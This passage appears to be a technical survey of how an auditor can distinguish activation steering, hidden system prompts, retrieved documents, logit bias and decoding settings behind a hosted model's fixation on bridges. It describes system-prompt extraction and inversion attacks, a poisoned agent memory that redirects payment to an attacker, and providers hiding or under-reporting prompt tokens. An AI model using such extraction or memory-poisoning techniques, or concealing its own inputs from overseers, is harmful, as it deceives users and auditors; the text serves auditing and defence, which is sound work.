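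At very high steering strengths, the reply stops depending on the question. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes scores for the next token. When the added vector λv is far larger than everything else in the stream, only the direction of v remains after rescaling, so every prompt leads to the same scores. At a strength of 200, a "maths" vector put words such as "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" among the ten most likely next tokens. Sometimes the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated into punctuation.

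The usable range between these extremes can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards generally harmful behaviour at 16 layers at once, and rated the coherence of 313 answers from 0 to 100. At strength 1, all 313 scored above 50, but only one showed the intended misbehaviour. Only 63 answers were still coherent at strength 3, and only four at strength 5. Steering so many layers probably made coherence drop more abruptly than steering one layer would.

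### Compared with a prompt

In the bridge case, a hidden prompt is the most likely alternative explanation to steering, so it is useful to compare steered text with prompted text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the two for 50 behaviours, on themes including pirates, personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and famous scientists. They added vectors at one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100.

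| | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 44.0 | 78.6 and 82.4 (two models) |
| Coherence | 49.3 | about 88 |
| Personality traits expressed | 90.8 | 87.9 (same model) |
| Public figures imitated | 51.4 | 89.1 (same model) |

Steered answers often showed the behaviour instead of addressing the question. As the steering strength rose, relevance and coherence fell steadily, while the behaviour peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded. The quality averages of 44 and 49 cover all trials, so a host that tuned the strength carefully would presumably get higher scores.

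Bas and Novak attribute the low score for public figures to the knowledge such a role requires, which a vector doesn't supply. If they are right, a hosted model that always introduces itself as the same retired bridge inspector, with the same career and opinions, is more likely to have been prompted or trained to do so than steered with a vector. Accurate facts about famous bridges are only weak evidence of prompting or training, because the clean copy can produce them too.

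*AxBench* reports similar results for a larger set of 500 concepts. For each concept, the models answered ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. With every steering method, the rating for following the instruction fell as strength rose. The overall score is a harmonic mean of the ratings, so an answer that gets zero on any one of them gets zero overall. Difference-of-means vectors scored far below prompting even though the benchmark picked the best strength for each concept, which suggests that many steered answers got zero on at least one rating. Prompting scored about 0.7 out of 2 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference-of-means vectors did about equally badly on both.

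The studies disagree about whether the concept fades at high steering strength. Bas and Novak found that it does, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it mostly levels off. In *AxBench*, the concept rating rose and then fell as steering got stronger at earlier layers, but kept rising, roughly, at later ones. The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A judge can't find a concept in a string of full stops, even if the probabilities of the concept's words remain high. Broken text that rarely mentions bridges could therefore still come from steering with a bridge vector.

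Better methods narrow the gap with prompting. A vector that *AxBench* trained by gradient descent scored 0.543, more than twice the score of difference-of-means vectors but still well below prompting. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards targets such as cats, coffee or a flattering tone while the models answered unrelated questions. An answer succeeded only if it showed the target and stayed readable, without flooding or repetition. An average of 47.6% of answers succeeded when they built vectors from the model's state just before it began to answer a prompt that asked for the target behaviour, compared with 19.8% when they averaged over finished answers instead. They injected the vectors in the same way in both cases. Clumsy text may therefore be a better sign of how skilfully the host steers than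 of whether it steers at all.

More recent work doesn't offer a dependable signature either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered with the output vectors of single neurons, which need no training, and did about as well as with trained methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B lost coherence as strength rose, while two variants that steered more selectively stayed more coherent. Uniform steering didn't lengthen that model's replies, so unusual length isn't a reliable sign of steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) designs interventions to imitate what a prompt does to the activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. An auditor will find less evidence of steering in the text as such imitation improves.

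### Answers that break off and start again

A more specific sign seems to be a model going off topic and then correcting itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting an unrelated autoencoder feature at every generated token. Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards "body positions", began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

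McKenzie and colleagues set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. With this steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and 3.8% of all answers both restarted and improved. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Vectors built from Wikipedia text instead of autoencoder features gave almost the same rate of successful restarts, 3.6%, so the effect isn't limited to one way of making the vector.

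Off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, whatever put the text there, so a restart doesn't show that the model was steered, or that it detected and resisted a steering vector. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers that had later restarted and gave them to the same model, unsteered, as the beginning of its own reply. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% under steering. A logit bias that forced the word "bridge" into a recipe might also cause restarts.

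Recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement in relevance after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of continuations written under the same steering in 447 cases. The average score was 8.7 with no on-topic text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length taken from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart. The rest of the improvement may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

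The auditor can adapt the control experiment by giving the clean copy the opening of one of the host's derailed chilli recipes and having it continue the text many times. If the clean copy soon returns to the chilli while the host keeps returning to cables in its own continuations, the cause is still acting on the host after the opening words. That would fit a vector added at every token, but it would also fit altered weights or a hidden prompt, which stays in the input throughout.

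Restarts are also easy to miss. If 7.4% of answers contain one, the auditor needs 39 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 1.2%, the auditor needs about 250. The rate peaks slightly below the calibrated strength, because weaker steering doesn't derail the answer enough to need correcting and stronger steering prevents coherent correction. Restarts also occur without steering. Models trained to reason at length often correct themselves, and McKenzie and colleagues raised the restart rate of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on examples of self-correction. The auditor therefore needs to compare the restart rate with that of the clean copy.

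### Steering that comes and goes

Everything so far assumes that the host adds the same vector at the same strength all the time. It need not. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, attach a small classifier to each steered layer. The classifier reads the activation h at each token and returns a number g(h) between 0 and 1, and the software blends the original activation with the steered one in that proportion. For plain addition, the blend comes to

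h' = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·(h + λv) = h + g(h)·λv.

Where g is near 0, the model runs almost as it would without steering. In the paper's illustration, ordinary steering towards "pear" makes the model mention pears whatever the prompt, while the gated version does so only when the prompt is about fruit. The paper also cites CAST, a method that makes a single yes-or-no decision about whether to steer a given input.

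A host could likewise gate its bridge vector so that it applies only to travel and leisure. The model would still suggest a suspension bridge for a free afternoon, but its chilli recipe wouldn't mention one. This would remove the most recognisable sign of steering, which is intrusion into unrelated answers. The replies would then look much like those of a model with a system prompt that said "when the user asks about travel, recommend a bridge". An auditor with access to the model's internals could see the steering strength change from token to token, but the text doesn't show it.

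Even constant steering can look as if it comes and goes. Gao (2026) observes in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* that the same vector can work on one input and fail on another. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) explains why no single strength may suit every input. The paper deals with diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, but this part of its argument doesn't depend on that. Each input has a threshold the strength must exceed before the concept appears, and above some maximum strength, some answers become unreadable. Suppose the question about the afternoon needs a strength of 3, the chilli recipe needs 8, and text starts to become unreadable at 6. Then no constant strength can put bridges into both answers and keep all the text readable. At a strength of 5, bridges will appear in the answer about the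 afternoon but not in the recipe, so the host will seem to be targeting leisure questions even if it didn't intend to.

### One vector, four behaviours

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that steering does not always have a smooth dose-response. If the host turned the strength up or down over several weeks, the auditor could not assume that only the number of bridges in the replies would change. The hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. It is commonly read to mean that a longer vector represents more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

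Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steered for a different task, and only that task, at each of four strengths. One task was to make replies negative in tone. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task, and their sum steered for a third task unrelated to either.

One can object that Hewitt searched for such vectors and that nobody would find them by subtracting averages. Hewitt anticipates this and replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on a notion of "natural" vectors should define it. This seems a fair challenge, but the experiments leave open how often an ordinary difference-of-means vector behaves this way. The S-shaped curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured suggest that it usually doesn't over a moderate range. Hewitt also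 grants that some directions may be truly linear.

If the hosted model is fixated on bridges in March and gloomy in April, the auditor can't conclude that the host swapped one intervention for another, because one vector at two strengths could in principle cause both. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also shows that large families of different vectors produce behaviour that an observer can't tell apart. So even an auditor who knew that the host was steering could not identify the vector from the replies.

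### Questions for the bridge model

The auditor should start with written answers. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 deliberately compromised models by steering them, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer takes one token, whereas in a long answer each odd word becomes part of the input for the next. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so the scores that held up in Anthropic's own steering experiments are only limited evidence that written answers were undamaged. The auditor should ask for several paragraphs at a time and put every question to the clean copy as well, both with and without a bridge instruction in its system prompt.

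The auditor asks about unrelated topics, such as chilli, tax returns, grief and sorting algorithms, with perhaps ten samples for each. Mentions of bridges in most answers, with a clear loss of relevance that the prompted copy doesn't show, would favour steering over a prompt, though a strange prompt or badly done fine-tuning could cause the same loss. If the answers mention bridges with no loss of quality, that would favour a prompt, though weak steering or a well-made vector remains possible. If answers to very different questions all repeat the same few words, the cause may be a vector that is far too strong. A negative frequency penalty should look different, because it would make the model repeat whatever subject each answer started with.

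**Paraphrases.** The auditor rewords the question about the free afternoon in twenty ways. If bridges appear in nearly every answer to some versions and in none to others, the cause may be a steering vector that is barely strong enough to change the answers. But how well a model follows instructions also varies with wording, so the variation is evidence of steering only if it is clearly greater than in the prompted copy.

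A steering vector for the concept of a bridge may well carry over into Spanish or Japanese, but a logit bias on the English token "bridge" would not. If the model also keeps mentioning *puentes* in its Spanish replies, a logit bias on English words becomes unlikely. A hidden prompt remains as likely as before, since a model can follow an English instruction while writing in Spanish. If the fixation on bridges disappears outside English, the auditor learns less, because a gate or a poorly made vector could also confine it to one language.

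**Requests to stop.** The auditor asks the model not to mention bridges, or to return to the subject if it strays. McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction of the second kind to their questions, and the share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the instruction led to more corrections without preventing the drift. If a hosted model agrees to stop, drifts back to cables, apologises and drifts again, that would fit steering better than a mild hidden prompt, which a direct request from the user might well override. A strict prompt that tells the model to ignore such requests could produce the same pattern, and so could fine-tuning. If the model stops mentioning bridges at once, a prompt becomes more likely, but the request might also override a weak steering vector. McKenzie and colleagues didn't run the same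 test on models with a hidden prompt, so the auditor has to measure how readily the prompted copy stops.

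## What traces do hidden system prompts and injected documents leave?

Hidden system prompts and injected documents are text in the model's input, so the model can repeat them, refer to them, follow them exactly and sometimes disregard them when asked. A steering vector has no wording, so the model can't recite it, whatever it is asked.

Exact compliance with a detailed instruction can be evidence against constant steering. Suppose a hidden prompt tells the model to mention one bridge per reply, in the last sentence, and never the Golden Gate. If the replies follow every part of this instruction, a constant steering vector is a poor explanation, because it adds the same push at every token, regardless of which bridges the reply has already mentioned or which one might come next. Fine-tuning could still teach the model such a rule.

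### The hidden prompt behind GPT-5

In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API without a system prompt, and the model replied with the correct date (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025). Weights fixed months earlier can't contain that day's date, so the service must have added it to the input. When Willison added a system prompt asking for French, the model gave the date in French, so his prompt hadn't replaced the hidden one.

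Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to write out what looked like the hidden text. It included a setting called "oververbosity", set to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison then asked the model for its oververbosity setting without mentioning the number, and it answered that the value was about 3 out of 10. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, quotes a hidden message with the same date line and much of the same wording. Two users are unlikely to get the same invented text by chance, though one may have read the other's post.

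The complaint also lists effects that a developer might have blamed on something else. The message discouraged Markdown and tables and stated a knowledge cutoff, which led the model to reject newer information that developers supplied. Another forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, quotes a later message for GPT-5.2 that bans emojis and openings such as "Great question". An auditor who noticed only that a model had stopped using emojis might reasonably have suspected fine-tuning.

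### Working backwards from the outputs

An auditor can try to reconstruct a prompt without asking the model about it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct the preceding text from the first model's next-token probabilities. On Llama 2 7B, the inverter recovered 27% of prompts word for word. Its token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of the prompt's tokens that it recovered, was 78 out of 100.

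Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the probabilities at up to 64 successive tokens. Part of a prompt may not affect the output until later in the reply, and models tend to echo their prompts, with chat models usually paraphrasing them. The method also needs far fewer log-probabilities per token. A model computes each logit by multiplying its last hidden state h by a row w of the readout matrix. The step that turns logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from all of them, so for any two tokens i and k,

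log pᵢ − log pₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ) · h.

If h contains D numbers, D suitable differences contain all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this means about 4,600 log-probabilities instead of 100,277.

The table compares the method with an earlier one that uses only text. The target in every case was Llama 2 Chat.

| Hidden text | Exact recovery, log-probabilities | Exact recovery, text only | Token F1 for each |
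|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 51% | 21% | 89 and 80 |
| Requests for code | 60% | 17% | 93 and 80 |
| Conversational requests | 13% | 1% | 66 and 43 |
| System prompts, two collections | not given | not given | 38 and 25; 34 and 32 |

System prompts were much harder to recover than user prompts, probably because developers train chat models not to reveal them. After further training on 50 system prompts from each collection, the scores rose to 51 and 44. With scores like these, the auditor might recover the words "mention" and "bridge" but miss a condition such as "only when the user asks about leisure". Prompts were also harder to recover from Llama 3 Instruct, a newer target, where 33% of general instructions were recovered exactly.

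A text-only method can gather more evidence about a system prompt by sending the service many different questions, since the same prompt precedes all of them. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) uses many outputs to infer a system prompt, but only one to infer a user's prompt.

An inverter always produces a prompt, even if there was no hidden prompt to recover. If the host had added a bridge vector instead, the inverter would still turn the altered probabilities into words, probably about bridges. To check a recovered prompt, the auditor can give it to the clean copy and compare the resulting log-probabilities with the host's. Because the auditor knows the readout matrix, they can also use the equation above to compute the host's last hidden state, provided the host hasn't changed the readout. If the recovered prompt is exact and the host changed nothing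 else, this state should match the clean copy's up to rounding. A small difference could mean that the prompt is slightly wrong or that the change in behaviour has a different cause. Under certain assumptions, provably no prompt reproduces steered activations exactly, but rounding makes exact agreement hard to test from outside.

### Prompts that models invent

Asking a model for its instructions is simpler, but the model may invent some or all of its answer. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports several versions of the system prompt of Bard, then Google's chatbot. One version described Bard as trained on text, and others as trained on text and code. The researchers had asked for translations of the prompt, which explains some of the variation, but the versions alone don't show which words were in the original.

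Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used an automated agent to question 41 commercial models about their system prompts. They reported success with all 41, counting a model as a success if its answers had an average similarity to one another of at least 0.7, where identical texts score 1. For most of the models, only the company could check whether the answers were true. Only Grok, whose altered prompts had caused public disputes in 2025, gave what the researchers classed as verbatim text. Of the rest, models making up 29% of the total gave detailed rules, and 68% gave only a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

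A chat model could produce such guidelines from its training, even without a system prompt. Twenty-nine of the 41 were open-weight models or community fine-tunes, and hosts may well have served some of these without one. The threshold may also be too easy to pass. Nazir and colleagues left this kind of similarity score out of their own results because earlier methods already scored very high on it.

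The checks against known prompts are more convincing. The text Zheng and colleagues got from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published. Their text for one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a similarity of 0.94 to text others had found by decompiling the software. The researchers also supplied prompts to four models. Over the course of these conversations, answers that agreed more with one another were also closer to the true prompt, with a correlation of 0.94, so consistency seems a good guide to accuracy when a prompt exists. None of these checks used a model known to have no prompt, so they don't show how often the method would produce a prompt when there is none.

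Models can be consistently wrong about themselves. In the same study, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never named the right one. Zheng and colleagues attribute such persistent errors to training data that contained outputs from other companies' models.

Steering could make a model's invented system prompts more consistent. If a bridge vector is active while the model makes up a prompt, the result will probably be about bridges. Because the vector acts on every attempt, the results may be similar enough to pass a similarity threshold. A shared subject is therefore weak evidence of a real prompt, much weaker than unusual wording or an arbitrary number that recurs across attempts. The auditor can measure the risk by asking the clean copy for its system prompt when it has none, first unaltered and then with a bridge vector added. If the steered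 copy invents similar instructions each time, similar instructions from the host are weak evidence of a real prompt.

Failing to extract a prompt also doesn't prove that there isn't one, since providers can tell the model not to disclose it. A simple instruction of this kind had little effect in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. The average similarity between the extracted and true prompts fell from 0.719 to 0.676, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it rose slightly. When the prompt also described known extraction techniques, the average fell to 0.587. A host could also block any reply that contains the prompt's wording.

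Suppose the auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that the host uses a hidden prompt, and that extraction would succeed 70% of the time if it did. If extraction fails, the chance of a hidden prompt falls only to 55%:

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 0.55.

### Testing a suspected prompt

If the auditor already has a suspected wording, perhaps from a leak, they can test whether the host uses it, which researchers call prompt membership inference. The auditor gives the suspected prompt to the clean copy and compares its replies with the host's, using a two-sample test. Zhu and colleagues' rank test readily detected hidden jailbreaking prompts. If the test finds a difference between the host and the clean copy without the prompt, but not with it, the suspected prompt explains the deviation at least as far as the test can measure.

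Apart from its usual false alarms, the test may wrongly reject the true prompt if the host has also quantized the model. Wrongly accepting a prompt is harder to control, because a paraphrase of the true prompt may pass when samples are small. The auditor should therefore test several other bridge prompts and a copy of the model steered with a bridge vector. If these also pass, the test can't distinguish the suspected prompt from them.

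A prompt's owner can prepare for such a test. *PromptCOS* (2025) is for companies that suspect others of copying their prompts. Before using a prompt, the owner optimises it together with a verification question and a distinctive answer. Later the owner sends the question to the suspected service, and a reply similar enough to the planned answer counts as a match. The auditor in the bridge case can't do this because the host wrote the prompt.

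### Token counts and response times

Added text also makes the input longer, while steering, fine-tuning and logit bias do not. Many services report how many input tokens they processed. If the auditor sends 12 tokens and the host reports 212, roughly 200 were added. A few of those are markers that separate turns in a conversation, which the auditor can count on the clean copy.

Some providers document what they add to the input. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the API includes a special system prompt whenever a developer supplies tools, which can add 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5. Search results also count as input. *Pricing* lists an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so retrieval can add far more tokens than a short hidden instruction would.

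A change of tokenizer can also raise the count. The current version of Anthropic's *Token counting* warns that a text comes to roughly 30% more tokens on its Fable and Mythos models than on models before Claude Opus 4.7. The auditor can separate these causes by sending texts of different lengths and fitting a line,

tokens reported = a + b × tokens sent,

where the clean copy's tokenizer supplies the number sent. A fixed hidden prompt of 200 tokens raises a, so texts of 10 and 1,000 tokens come back as 210 and 1,200. A tokenizer that produces 30% more tokens raises b, and the same texts come back as 13 and 1,300. If the excess instead changes with the subject of the question, retrieval is more likely.

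An unexplained excess in the token count is good evidence of added text, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it, because the provider reports the count itself. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested three systems for auditing such counts. Against one of them, a dishonest provider could inflate its count of hidden reasoning tokens by 1,469% on average without detection. These experiments concerned reasoning tokens and overcharging, but a host that wants to hide a prompt can leave it out of the count and forgo the income. Even honest counts may not match the bill. In May 2026, Anthropic stated that its token counts might include tokens that it had added automatically and didn't charge for.

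Response times are harder to interpret. A model has to process the whole input before it writes its first token, so a long input delays the reply. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains that providers reduce this delay by storing the results for the start of an input and reusing them when another request starts the same way. A hidden system prompt is the same for every user, so caching can remove most of the delay it would cause. Retrieved documents change with the question, so caching helps less, and the search itself takes time.

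In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured timing differences from outside and used them to show that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared stored results between users. A participant in the *TO OPENAI* thread pointed out that the hidden date in GPT-5's prompt is near the start of the input, so stored results stop matching when the date changes at midnight UTC. A developer with steady traffic might notice slower replies then, even if the model refused to discuss its prompt.

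### Documents that the service retrieved

*E-MIA* (2026) describes a typical retrieval system as one that selects the passages most relevant to each question. The injected text therefore depends on the question, while a system prompt usually stays the same. In the bridge case, a question about a free afternoon in New York might bring in a visitor's guide to the Brooklyn Bridge, and a question about London might bring in a page on Tower Bridge. If small changes in wording make the host's model switch from one set of detailed facts to another, retrieval is a good explanation. A broken index that returns the same pages for every question would look more like a hidden prompt.

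The auditor can also search the web for unusual phrases from the replies. A long exact match with a civil engineering page suggests that the page was in the input. But models memorise some of their training text, so the auditor should check whether the clean copy produces the same passage.

Knowledge of events after the training data ends is stronger evidence. If the host's model correctly reports that a bridge closed yesterday, it almost certainly read this in its input. Steering can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain, and fine-tuning would have to be very recent to do so. The text could have come from a search or from the system prompt. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes a passage from a Claude system prompt about events in June and July 2026, when Anthropic suspended and then restored access to two models. According to the passage, Claude knows about these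 events "only from this notice". A system prompt can carry a few such facts, whereas a model with a search tool should be able to answer questions about recent events on many unrelated subjects.

An auditor who suspects a particular document can best check for it by asking about details found only there. Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with 30 ordinary-looking questions per document, at a cost of less than two cents. At a 1% false-positive rate, they correctly identified about twice as many of the documents present as earlier methods did. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. Both methods are attacks on private document collections. If the suspected document is instead a public page about bridges, the auditor first has to confirm that the clean copy can't answer the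 questions from its training.

The most direct test is to remove a document and see whether the behaviour changes. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar test on AI agents that retrieve memories (notes stored from earlier sessions). They return the agent to its state just before an action and run it twice with the same settings and random seed. The first run uses the original memories. For the second, a language model rewrites one memory to remove any suspicious instruction while keeping the harmless facts. If the two runs differ, they attribute the difference to that memory.

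Reading the documents may not be enough to identify which one caused the behaviour. In one example, an agent booking a flight retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious by the usual measures but was harmless, while a routine-looking one directed payment to an attacker. Only rewriting the routine-looking memory prevented the harm. The drawback is that testing each memory this way requires another run of the agent.

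An outside auditor can't edit the host's documents, but may be able to switch off search or delete stored memories. If the model then stops mentioning bridges, retrieval is the likely cause. But switching off search may also change something else. On Anthropic's API, for example, removing every tool also removes the system prompt that comes with them. Leaving an unrelated tool in place avoids this.

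### When examples and vectors have the same effect

If the auditor finds no trace of hidden text, the behaviour alone may not show whether the cause is a prompt or a vector. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that both change how strongly the model believes that a concept applies. In their account, text in the input adds evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence. If p is the model's probability for the concept, the two effects add up on the scale of log-odds:

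log(p / (1 − p)) = b + a·m + γN^(1−α).

b is the starting belief, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the input. The constants a, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. The exponent is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They put up to 128 example answers in the input and varied the steering strength. They fitted the formula's constants at some strengths and used them to predict behaviour at others. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98.

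Suppose, with invented values, that b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds of answering "yes", because √36 cancels the −6. With a steering strength of 1, it needs only 16. The model answers "yes" half the time in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from that rate whether steering contributed.

The experiments tested this equivalence only for concepts with two alternatives, with one method of making vectors, and on fairly small models. The formula also breaks down at high steering strengths. The formula predicts the probability of a short answer, so it doesn't conflict with Bas and Novak's finding that steered text was less coherent than prompted text.

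The formula also implies that an auditor could look for a difference by adding examples, which should shift a steered model more than a prompted one that starts at the same probability. With the same invented values, a hidden prompt with four examples and a vector of strength 1 both give log-odds of −4, or a probability of about 2%. If the auditor adds 16 examples to each, the steered model reaches −6 + 2 + √16 = 0, or 50%. The prompted model, which now has 20 examples, reaches only −6 + √20 ≈ −1.5, or about 18%, because each example adds less than the one before and four were already in the hidden prompt. This would apply to hidden prompts made up of examples, but most system prompts consist of instructions, and the formula doesn't specify how many examples an instruction is equivalent to.

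## What do output probabilities reveal about logit bias and decoding settings?

Logit bias and decoding settings act after the network finishes computing, so they change the probabilities by simple arithmetic. Prompts, fine-tuning and steering act earlier, and the rest of the network transforms their effects before they reach the output. An auditor who can see the host's next-token probabilities can therefore check whether simple arithmetic turns the clean copy's probabilities into the host's.

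### What each change does to the log-odds

The log-odds between two tokens i and k are the difference between their logits:

log(pᵢ/pₖ) = zᵢ − zₖ.

The auditor gives the host's model and the clean copy the same text and compares their log-odds. If the host adds a bias b to token i and nothing to k, their log-odds rise by b, whatever the text. Two tokens without a bias keep the same log-odds against each other. Because token i gains equally against all the others, its probability p becomes

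p′ = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ).

Suppose the host adds 2 to the logit of "bridge", which multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. When the clean copy gives "bridge" a probability of 0.01, the host's model gives it 0.07. When the clean copy gives it 0.20, perhaps in a sentence about crossing a river, the host's model gives it 0.65. The log-odds rise by 2 in both cases, although the probability rises by 6 percentage points in the first and 45 in the second.

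A logit bias towards "bridge" doesn't directly raise the probability of synonyms or translations. "Viaduct" and "tunnel" both lose probability when "bridge" gains it, and the ratio between them stays the same. Vocabularies also usually have separate tokens for "bridge", "Bridge" and "bridges", and the host has to list each one to bias it. If "bridge" becomes more likely in the middle of a sentence but "Bridge" doesn't at the start of one, a logit bias is a much better explanation than steering, because a steering vector is unlikely to affect only one spelling.

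Temperature multiplies every log-odds by 1/T. Suppose the clean copy gives "ferry" 60%, "bridge" 30% and "tunnel" 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and the log-odds of "ferry" against "bridge" double from 0.69 to 1.39. If the auditor plots the host's log-odds against the clean copy's, the points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1/T, except for any token with a bias.

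Top-k and top-p scale up the probabilities of the remaining tokens by a common factor, so the ratios among them don't change. With top-k set to 2, "tunnel" disappears from the example above, while "ferry" and "bridge" rise to 67% and 33%, keeping their ratio of two to one. Top-k always leaves the same number of tokens, while top-p leaves fewer when the probability is concentrated on a few of them.

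Penalties depend on the text so far. A frequency penalty f subtracts f from a token's logit for each time the token has already appeared. If f is −0.5, the logit of "bridge" gets no bonus before the word first appears, 0.5 after one appearance and 2 after four. An auditor who saw only a long reply might mistake this for a logit bias of 2. The first token of the reply would normally distinguish the two, although some engines also count tokens in the prompt for certain penalties.

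Steering changes the last hidden state h. If Δh is the change in h and wᵢ is the row of the readout matrix for token i, the log-odds between i and k shift by

(wᵢ − wₖ)·Δh.

If the operator added λv directly to the last hidden state, Δh would be the same after every text. Steering would then add a fixed bias to each token's logit, largest for the tokens whose rows align most closely with v. "Viaduct" and "cable" would probably rise along with "bridge". Operators usually steer at an earlier layer, and the later layers transform the vector differently depending on the text, so the log-odds of "bridge" might rise by 3 in a question about leisure and by 0.5 in a recipe.

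Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much these shifts vary between contexts. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues solved, steering raises each token's logit by λM(z), which differs between tokens but not between contexts. A shift that spreads to related words is therefore probably a more reliable sign of steering than one that varies with context.

| Change | Log-odds of "bridge" | Log-odds among other words | Does the shift depend on the text? |
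|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias b on "bridge" | Rise by b | Unchanged | No |
| Temperature T | Multiplied by 1/T | Multiplied by 1/T | The factor doesn't |
| Top-k, top-p | Unchanged if it survives | Unchanged among survivors | Only in which tokens survive |
| Frequency penalty | Shift with each earlier use | Shift for other repeated words | Yes, through the word counts |
| Steering | Usually rise | Related words usually shift too | Usually |

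Like steering, a hidden prompt or fine-tuning would produce log-odds shifts that vary with the text and spread to related words. Log-odds can therefore separate a change made after the network from one made before or inside it, but they can't distinguish steering from these other causes.

### Probabilities from before and after the bias

The probabilities the host returns may not be the ones it samples from. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), vLLM and OpenAI's API typically compute log-probabilities from the raw logits, whatever the sampling temperature. According to *How to get probs directly*, a thread on vLLM's forum, vLLM computes them before applying temperature, top-k and top-p. vLLM also has an optional mode, updated in pull request 22387, that returns the values after all these adjustments.

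A logit bias doesn't change returned probabilities that are computed from the raw logits, but the auditor can look for its effect by comparing those probabilities with the sampled text. Suppose the service reports a probability of 1% for "bridge" at one position, and the auditor repeats the request 1,000 times and gets "bridge" there 70 times. Something must have changed the probabilities after the model computed the raw logits. Steering, a hidden prompt and fine-tuning can't explain the mismatch, because each would have changed the raw logits and so the reported 1% as well. A logit bias is the natural explanation if the other words' frequencies have the same ratios to one another as their reported probabilities.

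The auditor first has to know whether the service returns values from the raw logits or final values. If the service lets users set the temperature, the auditor can send the same prompt at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. Values from the raw logits will be the same both times, apart from noise, while final values will change. The auditor can also set a logit bias to see whether the reported values include biases, though a dishonest host could still fake the values.

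### How many samples text alone requires

Without log-probabilities, the auditor can estimate a token's probability by sending the same text many times and counting how often the token comes next. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes this for services that return only text, such as Claude.

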